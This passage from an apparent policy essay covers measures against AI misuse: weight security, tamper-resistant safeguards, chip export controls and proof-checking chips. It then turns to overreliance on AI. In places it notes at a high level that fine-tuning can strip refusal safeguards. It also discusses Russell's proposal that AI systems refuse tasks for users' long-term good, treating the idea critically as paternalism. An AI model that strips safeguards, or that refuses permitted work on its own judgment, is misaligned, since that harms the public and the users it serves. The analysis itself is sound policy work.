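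Security can be useful well below the highest level. Most people with harmful aims don't control a spy agency, so a company that can stop ordinary criminals can keep nearly all of them from stealing a model's parameters. But one successful thief can pass the parameters on to everybody else, so the company needs enough security to stop the most capable thief who is willing to share them.

Securing a model's parameters is pointless if the developer decides to publish them. Publishing helps researchers, small companies and defenders, and it may add little danger if attackers already have something nearly as good. However, the developer can't undo it if the risks turn out to be large. So when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, there is good reason to keep it private for a few months while defenders use it, and the developer can still publish it later if the risks turn out to be small.

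In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted models anyone could already download, and the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule formally withdrew it in November 2026, including the control on parameters. American export policy now concentrates on chips, which help a builder more than a modifier.

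In his statement to the Senate, Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself with the authorities and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This would make open models much easier to police, but, like refusal training, the code would work only if people couldn't remove it.

### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards that a modifier can't easily remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attempts to retrain them, so that the safeguards would survive real attempts. These safeguards were much harder to remove than those of ordinary models. But later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the tests can make such safeguards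 look far more durable than they are.

Another approach is to keep a model from learning anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with about seven billion parameters on the rest. These models did as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than earlier safeguards could withstand.

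The method limits only what the model has learned, so the model can still use dangerous information it gets elsewhere. The models were also small by 2025 standards. The method would presumably be harder to apply to hacking, because a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

A safeguard could be worthwhile even if a determined expert can remove it. If removing it takes $100,000 and a skilled team instead of $100 and an afternoon, far fewer people will manage it. But for an open-weight model this only delays the problem, because one person who succeeds can publish the altered version.

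### Controls on chips

A malicious builder can build his own model, but he needs a large number of advanced chips to do it. Chips are much easier to control than software. Russell (2023) pointed out in his Senate testimony that very few companies make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

Governments already control some chemicals in this way. In an interview with Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, Russell noted that companies selling the ingredients of chemical weapons have to know their customers and report unusually large orders. He thought that makers of drones and of chips for self-driving cars could do the same, which would prevent anyone from secretly assembling a huge number of autonomous weapons. He conceded that people could still make a few at home. Chip controls, which are good at catching someone who needs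 100,000 chips, are also poor at catching someone who needs only 100.

The United States has the most important export controls because many advanced chips depend on American technology. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November.

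Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in a restricted country. The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and they can't go ahead with a sale if the data centre won't provide enough information, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies.

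This rule targets rival countries and would catch Dr Evil only by luck. It wouldn't apply to him if he registered his company in Switzerland and told nobody about his plans. Still, data centre operators who have to investigate their customers to comply with it may notice other things about them.

### Why cheaper training weakens these controls

A limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. The table below shows how long 750 chips would need to repeat the final training runs of four models. It uses the same estimates and chip speed as the earlier table of training costs.

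| Model | Released | Operations in training | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

The limit would have been a serious obstacle to training Grok 4, but a much smaller one to training Kimi K2.5, which is about as capable. If better methods halved the computing needed for such a model every nine months, the seven months would shrink to less than two after a year and a half. Better training methods weaken the American limit, but faster chips don't, because it is set in terms of processing performance rather than the number of chips.

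Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to investigate more and more ordinary businesses. Eventually they would be checking universities and hospitals for an ability that thousands of people already had.

Rules on reporting have the same problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. By Epoch AI's estimates, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2.5 reached this figure, although the Commission can also designate models below it. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 uses the same figure to decide which developers must disclose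 how they manage severe risks.

Russell told the Senate that such rules needn't be a heavy burden. He noted that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. This is a good answer to companies that complain about paperwork, but Dr Evil won't comply with reporting rules. They help against him only indirectly, because officials who know which large training runs are legitimate can look into the others.

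### Chips that refuse to run unsafe software

Russell more ambitiously proposes making chips that won't run unsafe software. In December 2025, the journalist Damian Whitworth reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* that Russell thought this was the most promising way to prevent unsafe AI. Russell had explained the idea to the Senate two years earlier. Today's computers run any program that they don't recognise as malicious, but he wants computers to run only programs that they can verify are safe.

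In the simple version, the chip checks for a digital signature, a code that only an approved company can produce but any chip can verify. Many web browsers already check software this way. Signatures would be a strong defence against modifiers, because changing even one parameter makes a model's signature invalid. But they would also stop honest researchers from altering models, and somebody would have to decide which companies could sign. Signed software could still be unsafe, because a signature only proves who made it.

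In the full version, the software comes with a mathematical proof of its own safety, and the chip checks the proof. The computer scientist George Necula described this technique, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. It relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, just as a sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Nobody has to trust the developer, because a false proof fails the check.

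This would stop both modifiers and builders, provided that they couldn't get other chips. Unfortunately, much of what it requires doesn't exist yet:

- **A definition of safety.** Russell told the Senate that nobody knows how to write a rule that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity. He suggested starting with proofs that a system will not do certain specific things, such as copy itself or break into other computers.
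- **A way to prove it.** Researchers can prove facts about some conventional programs, but not about how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters will behave in every situation. Russell calls the inner workings of such models a mystery.
- **New hardware everywhere.** Existing chips would go on running anything until they wore out. Every country that can make advanced chips would also have to take part, including China, or Dr Evil would buy his chips from the one that didn't.

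Even with all this in place, the definition would have to cover harm to other people, since a machine proven always to obey its owner would obey Dr Evil if he owned it.

### How far the comparison with malware goes

Russell turned to hardware because he had given up on policing software. The main reason he gives for his pessimism is the comparison with malware in his *Daedalus* essay, which fits some malicious actors much better than others.

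The comparison with computer viruses fits the malicious modifier well. The parameters of an open-weight model are a file, so anyone can copy them for almost nothing and nobody can recall them. Russell told the Senate that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible", and decades of experience with viruses support him. With both viruses and modified models, the police also have to find people who may live in another country and look like any other computer user.

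Malware is a poor comparison for the builder, because a teenager can write a virus on an old laptop, while training a leading model takes millions of dollars, skilled staff and chips that only a few factories can make. Police can't watch every laptop, but they can watch those factories and the largest data centres.

But the cost of training protects people only until someone finishes training a model. After that the model is a file, and if its owner publishes it or a thief steals it, the comparison with malware applies again. As training gets cheaper, builders will also gradually become more like malware authors.

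Existing defences against malware also give some grounds for hope. In the same essay, Russell mentions that phone apps already have to meet standards that a machine can check. Phones that accept only approved apps work much like the chips he wants, and most people don't mind the loss of freedom. But people accept these limits because they want protection from malware. Dr Evil wants to run the dangerous software himself, so the limits would stop him only if he couldn't buy a computer without them.

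### Policing, professional culture and bans

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell called for a change of culture in his own profession as well as policing, and he explained the cultural change in his interview with Ford. Civil engineers don't boast that their bridges stay up, because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. He wants people in AI to think of safety the same way, so that "good AI" means AI that people can control and correct.

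Dr Evil would find it harder to hire engineers if they regarded unsafe AI as disgraceful. If textbooks taught only designs that stay under control, he would also be less likely to destroy the world by accident, since he would learn from the same textbooks as everyone else. Neither change would alter his aims, however, and an AI he could control might make him more likely to conquer the world.

A society that didn't trust policing or culture could ban intelligent machines altogether. Russell mentions two fictional examples. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), people have destroyed most of their machines after a scholar persuaded them that machines would evolve and replace humanity. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), humanity has fought a war against thinking machines, and a religious commandment forbids making a machine that resembles a human mind. In both stories the ban is custom as well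 as law, so people enforce it on one another.

A ban would still need enforcement, because Dr Evil could break that law too. In Herbert's later novels, engineers on the planet Ix make machines that test the limits of the commandment. But a ban would make Dr Evil's task much harder. He would have no powerful AI service to misuse and no powerful model to steal, so he would have to build his own, without published research or a large chip industry to help him. A ban would also deprive everyone else of the benefits of AI, including its use in defence.

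Russell regards bans as drastic and hopes for something milder. In October 2025 he signed an open letter against developing superintelligence before people can do so safely. Whitworth described the letter as a call for a ban, but Russell told Handelsblatt that he didn't mean it that way. He wants developers to wait until they can make such systems safe in a way that convinces scientists and has broad public acceptance. If that never happens, the wait would amount to a permanent ban.

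### Which measures work against whom

The table summarises how far each measure would work against each kind of actor.

| Measure | Malicious user | Malicious modifier | Malicious builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops most attempts | Weak, since he can often undo it | No effect |
| Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks | Stop many attempts and close accounts | No effect | No effect |
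| Restricted release | Works unless he passes the checks | No effect on stolen or published models | No effect |
| Securing the parameters and not publishing them | No effect | Works until somebody steals them | Stops him copying the design |
| Safeguards that survive alteration | Little extra effect | Raise his costs | No effect |
| Chip export controls | No effect | Limit how many copies he can run | Work if he is in a restricted country and needs many chips |
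| Reporting of large training runs | No effect | No effect | Makes secret runs easier to notice |
| Safety-checking chips (not yet possible) | Depends on what the proof covers | Would work | Would work |
| Defences outside the AI system | Work | Work | Work unless his system finds a way round them |

Most measures have gaps because they try to keep a dangerous ability away from people. The last row covers what everyone else can do once somebody has that ability.

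### Preparing for the day when attackers have it

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that governments should put much more effort into that kind of preparation. Like Pilz and colleagues, she expects dangerous abilities to spread as they become cheaper. Trying to stop this would mean controlling more and more people as the price fell. She would rather treat the delay before an ability becomes common as an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare for it.

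How long a buffer defenders need depends on the defence. Six months may be enough to repair a web browser, but it isn't enough to build a vaccine factory. Suppose open-weight models catch up with a new ability after six months. If defenders take one month to notice the ability, three to develop fixes and four to install them, they will be exposed for two months. Restricted release is therefore more useful as a way to give defenders time than as a permanent solution, and it helps only if they use that time. A company can help by giving defenders its model before anyone else, as OpenAI did with Astra.

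Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should lie downstream of the model, at the point where someone tries to use its output to do harm. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into giving away passwords. A model that writes an email asking staff to log in to a website can't tell whether the website is genuine. Email providers and web browsers are better placed to check, and they can do so no matter which model or person wrote the email.

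This argument is convincing for requests that are harmless in most contexts, but less so for instructions on making a biological weapon, which few people need for innocent reasons. There are downstream defences against biological weapons too. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Malicious users, modifiers and builders would all need the physical material, so screening can stop any of them. But it works only if every supplier does it, and Russell's 2023 testimony shows that some did not. Under a 2024 American framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

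AI has helped defenders most visibly in software repair. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes tools that look for a flaw, prepare a fix and check that it blocks the attack. Engineers review the fix before they use it. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on searching the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and prepared fixes for 948 potential flaws, at about $1,300 each. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the problems it found and confirmed that 95 per cent of those were genuine.

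OpenAI sells these tools, so it has an incentive to publicise their successes. A fix also protects nobody until people install it, and GLM-5.3 exploited this delay in the Firefox experiment. Defenders therefore need to both write and deliver fixes faster. Delivering fixes may be harder than writing them for devices that people rarely update, such as old routers and hospital equipment.

Downstream defences have a great advantage over the other measures because they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is or where he got his model. They would even give some protection against a malicious developer or head of government. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and they doubt that it will suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm such defences. Russell's Dr Evil has a machine that plans better than people do and could look for the weakest defence.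 Defenders might get only one chance to learn from their mistakes. Stronger downstream defences are probably the best investment against the criminals of 2026, but they would have to be good enough before the first serious attack if superhuman AI fell into the wrong hands.

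## Safeguards against overuse, and conflicts between the two sets of safeguards

Better defences against attackers do nothing to reduce overuse, because overuse comes from people who willingly delegate too much, usually for good reasons.

Suppose a water company has 20 operators who can all run its plant by hand, and would need four of them in an emergency. Software now runs the plant, and each operator has to practise for 50 hours a year to keep up the manual skill. After 16 of them stop practising, the company saves 800 hours a year and still has the four it needs. When a seventeenth stops, it can no longer run the plant without the software. She had the same good reason to stop as the others, and unless somebody is keeping count, nobody will notice that her decision mattered more.

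Taking the software away would deprive the company of something that works well. Remedies for overuse have to change how companies design software, what they make money from selling, what people practise and what people admire in one another.

### Software that makes people think first

Some designs make people think before they accept a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrate in meals, with suggestions from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed a suggestion with an explanation.

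People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy mental effort than for people who dislike it, who are presumably the most tempted to delegate and so may need the most help.

The experiment measured overreliance but not lasting skill, which Buçinca and other colleagues tested in 2025 with 628 people. Their software predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why its own answer was different. People who got these explanations later made better decisions alone than people who got ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were just as accurate. This is encouraging because the method doesn't depend on making the software annoying. The tutoring chatbot in the Turkish school trial is another sign that design can prevent some of the harm.

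### Practice without the machine

Airlines also rely on training and practice. Since 2019, American airlines have had to give their pilots simulator training that includes flying departures and arrivals by hand. Since 2013, the American regulator has also advised, but not required, airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when appropriate. Judging by the Boeing 747 study, pilots probably also need to practise finding their position without a map display.

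Medicine has rules that regulators could adapt. American doctors who interpret mammograms (breast X-rays) must read at least 960 every two years. The rule doesn't require them to read any without AI. If it required one in ten, a doctor who read the minimum would read about one a week unaided. This needn't harm patients, because the doctor could write down her own opinion before looking at the software's. Hospitals would also get a regular record of how well their doctors read mammograms without AI.

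These rules are possible because pilots and doctors need permission to work, and because their mistakes can kill people. For everyday skills that don't require a license, such as writing letters or planning a budget, Russell looks to culture and education. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he asks what kind of culture would produce adults who "retain curiosity and autonomy and vigor", but he doesn't have a detailed answer. Schools can at least set some exams without AI, so that pupils have a reason to learn and teachers can see whether they have learned.

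In the knowledge-collapse model, much of the benefit of studying goes to others, which suggests subsidies as a further remedy. A government could pay people to train in fields where machines do most of the work. It might be hard to persuade taxpayers to pay for training surgeons who will seldom operate, although they already pay for soldiers they hope never to send to war.

### Who decides when help is bad for you?

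Russell hopes that machines will sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying their child's shoelaces. On the Mindscape podcast, he imagined machines telling the whole human race to tie its own shoelaces.

The comparison with parents is less reassuring than it looks, because an adult user already has the right to make her own decisions and can buy a more obliging machine. A child can't replace her parents, and they know that she will need the skill and will one day make her own decisions.

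Russell answers the charge of paternalism by saying that the machine would be following its owner's long-term wishes. But those can conflict with what the owner wants at the moment. Suppose a girl needs 30 mornings of practice, at three minutes a morning, before she can tie her laces quickly. On Sunday she says she wants to learn. On Monday the bus is coming and she wants the machine to do it. If the machine follows only her wish at the time, it may tie her laces every morning and she will never learn, even though learning would take only an hour and a half. If it follows only her long-term wish, she will miss the bus.

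A good parent would tie the girl's laces on Monday and teach her to tie them on Saturday. To do the same, a machine has to judge which of her wishes matters more on each occasion. Russell cites a result that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take actions that "expand the set of actions available to the human". But the machine can't use this result to choose between tying her laces and teaching her, because both give her more options, the first this morning and the second next year.

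Asking her how she feels doesn't settle it either. Russell described the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between an experiencing self, which feels each moment, and a remembering self, which judges an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. Someone learning the violin may dislike most of the practice but later be very glad she did it. If the software asks for a rating during practice, it will probably learn that she wants an easier piece.

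People may not know what they want until they have tried it. Russell's example is a school leaver who has to choose between coal mining and library work with only a vague idea of what either is like. Likewise, a person who has never written anything well can't easily tell how much she would lose by leaving all her writing to a machine.

Russell warns that a machine might also gradually change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. It could make its owner content to depend on it, and she would then report that it served her perfectly.

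Letting people bind themselves in advance is one way to reduce the paternalism. Some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry, and the owner of an AI assistant could likewise choose a setting on Sunday that she can't change until the following Sunday. She would still be in charge, since she made the rule. This works only for people who see the problem coming, so it wouldn't help young children or anyone who is already content to depend on the machine.

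Somebody still has to decide which skills are worth keeping. A child who wears shoes with Velcro straps loses little by never learning to tie laces. A man with severe arthritis may be more independent with a machine that ties his laces, and it would be cruel to refuse him one.

The objection to paternalism is much weaker when other people depend on the skill, because the rule then protects them rather than the person who has to practise. Making surgeons practise without AI protects their patients, and keeping four water operators trained protects a town. So governments can require practice in skills that a society needs without deciding how people should live. They have much less justification for interfering when someone uses AI for something personal, such as writing birthday cards.

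### Why would a company sell the less obliging machine?

Some customers will pay for an AI that refuses to do some tasks for its users, especially if they are buying it for somebody else. A head teacher might choose a chatbot that won't write students' essays, because she doesn't have an essay to hand in herself. But most people buy for themselves, and like a student with an essay due that night, they will often choose the product that does more for them.

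Employers may also disregard safeguards against overuse. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) thinks that companies that buy AI models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" against overreliance because they have incentives to do so. For example, a firm that wants more work done this month may turn off a feature that makes its staff think first.

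Russell told 80,000 Hours that some companies, such as Microsoft, were asking for regulation because competition otherwise forced them to behave badly. He has proposed an "FDA for algorithms", named after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Companies would have to test software on groups of users before releasing it to everyone. If a test showed that a video recommendation system made people's views more extreme, for example, the company couldn't sell it until it had fixed the problem.

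A regulator could test for overuse in a similar way. It could give one group the software for a month and another group none, then ask both to do the same work unaided. This test would probably have detected the problem with the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial. It wouldn't detect a profession dying out over 40 years, and companies change their software so often that a regulator might still be testing one version when the next came out.

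### Laws on automation bias and human-like AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, deals with overreliance on high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

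A doctor who has forgotten how to read X-rays gains little from being aware of automation bias, because she can't make a better judgment herself. The law is stricter about certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This at least makes people do some checking, though they may do it badly.

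These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?* that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. Companies therefore have more time to adopt AI before they have to design it for human oversight.

China has regulated a different kind of overuse. Its rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have forbidden companies to design these services with the aim of addicting users or replacing human company. It would also have required companies to look for signs of emotional dependence and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

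The draft went further than Article 14 by covering machines that give their users exactly what they want. But users can easily ignore a reminder, and a company can't look for emotional dependence without closely watching what people tell its chatbot. The lonely man in the earlier example might reasonably prefer to keep his dependence private.

Russell wants a law against machines that impersonate people, perhaps with exceptions in medicine for patients who find it hard to confide in a human. That would protect people from fraud, but it would do little about companionship, because a lonely man who talks to a machine for company already knows it is a machine.

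### How experts and companies rank the two dangers

Experts rank misuse far above overreliance as a danger for the next few years. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

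For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent on average. With sensible and affordable precautions, they put it at 12 per cent. For power centralisation, in which a few groups gain wealth and control through AI, the averages were 18 per cent without new precautions and 11 per cent with them.

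Overreliance ranked twentieth of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most. This may be partly because they rated severity only for risks they knew well, but could choose any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but not loss of skill.

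The low ranking is therefore weak evidence against Russell's worry, which is about generations rather than the five years to 2030. One participant wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which makes it hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. Another was especially concerned about the loss of human agency because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within those five years, when few people would be paying attention.

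The high figures for misuse should also be read with some caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a good record in forecasting. The 21 per cent chance of catastrophe also includes outcomes without a million deaths, because a large enough financial loss would count. One participant thought that cyberattacks already cause that much damage every year.

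Large companies also pay more attention to misuse than to overuse, at least in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues studied 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: all of the top 100 and a random 100 of the next 900. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised in any of its documents that the risk existed or was relevant. The middle column below covers only companies in sectors that the Delphi experts had judged extremely vulnerable to that risk.

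| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it | Top 100 companies in extremely vulnerable sectors | Estimate for the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 56% | 16% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 49% | 11% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues think companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. The table fits this explanation. A bank loses money when criminals use AI to defraud it, but it may save money when its staff stop learning to assess loans. If that happens at every bank, much of the harm falls on society.

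A company's silence doesn't prove that it does nothing, since it might train its staff carefully without mentioning it. A company might also publish good principles and ignore them. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed on a stock exchange, so it doesn't cover what some of the most important developers say about overreliance.

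Reporting requirements can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to similar European companies, after they had to publish them. To guard against overuse, companies could usefully report how long they could keep their essential services running without AI, which would require the water company to count its operators.

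### Fewer suppliers, more dependence

Some safeguards against misuse make overuse worse. If governments let only two or three well-guarded companies run the most powerful AI, Dr Evil has fewer models to steal and fewer laboratories to copy, but everyone else depends on them. One Delphi participant imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, so that people lost the ability to think critically and the companies gained influence over them.

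Suppose ten hospitals use AI to read scans, and any supplier's system fails on 1 per cent of days. If they all use the same supplier, all ten lose their AI together on those days. If each has a different supplier and the failures are independent, at least one hospital loses its AI on 9.6 per cent of days, but all ten almost never do on the same day. The average number of hospitals affected is the same in both cases, but with different suppliers, a hospital that loses its AI can usually send its patients to another hospital where the AI still works.

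Open-weight models make customers less dependent on any one company. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws the model. Open models do less to reduce dependence on AI itself, because doctors can forget how to read X-rays just as easily with an open model as with a closed one. Open weights also let people with malicious aims modify a model and keep using it after the developer withdraws it.

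A compromise would be to have several guarded suppliers and make it easy for customers to switch. A trusted public body could also keep a copy of each important model and run it for customers if the supplier failed. The extra copies would give thieves more places to steal a model from, so this would make sense only for services that people can't do without.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models creates a different conflict. A model that has learned nothing about biological threats is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a doctor facing a strange outbreak. That matters little as long as some people understand such diseases. If students have stopped learning about them because AI does most of the other work in medicine, nobody may be able to recognise an attack. This safeguard against misuse therefore makes it more important to keep training human experts.

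### Fighting AI with AI

Defenders may also have to delegate more than they would like. Delphi participants pointed out that attackers and defenders already use AI against each other, and one expected that only people who could expand their defences as fast as the attacks grew would have much chance. If an attack spreads through a company's network in ten minutes and an analyst needs half an hour to understand it, the company has to let software respond before she has decided what to do.

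This is sensible, but it can have the same result as in the hospital that stopped training radiologists. After a few years of reading reports about attacks the software has already stopped, the analyst may no longer be able to tell a real attack from a false alarm. She might not notice if an attacker took over the software itself. The safeguard against misuse would then be a case of overuse, and would give the next attacker a better target.

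Companies can limit this by letting software take only actions that people can easily undo on its own authority. For example, it could disconnect a suspicious computer for an hour, but a person would have to approve deleting the computer's files. The distinction is less useful in an intensive care unit, where an hour without a computer could kill a patient.

Misuse does more damage to people who have already overused AI. They are easier to fool because, as one Delphi participant observed, tools that are nearly always right make people lose their suspicion. They are also less able to carry on when an attacker switches the tools off.

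### Keeping the ability to work by hand

Manual fallbacks, meaning ways to keep a service going without its usual machines, protect people from both misuse and overuse. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours, largely by sending workers to operate the switches by hand. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some of its factories switched to manual work. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help, but this will not be possible once everyone who remembers the old methods has died.

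A fallback also makes an attack less profitable. Suppose a factory needs ten days to repair its systems after an attack. If its workers can produce 60 per cent of the normal output by hand, it loses the equivalent of four days' production instead of ten. A gang demanding a ransom then has less to bargain with. A fallback wouldn't deter someone who only wants to cause destruction, but it would reduce the damage.

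The United States Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, years after dropping the subject. It did so partly because it feared that an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. The lessons also preserve a skill the navy was losing because its machines worked so well.

Regular drills would show whether a fallback still works. A hospital department could spend a day in a simulator without AI, and the water company could ask its operators to run the plant by hand once a year. The drill would give the operators practice, prepare them for an attack and show how many still had the skill. One Delphi participant compared cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can learn to recover from.

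Fallbacks cost money every year and may go unused for decades. A company without one can charge less than a competitor that has one until something goes wrong, so governments will probably have to require them for services such as water, electricity and hospitals. The requirement would have to cover equipment as well as staff. People can still run many of today's plants by hand because engineers built them for human operators, but a plant that AI designs for other machines to run may have no valves that a person can turn.
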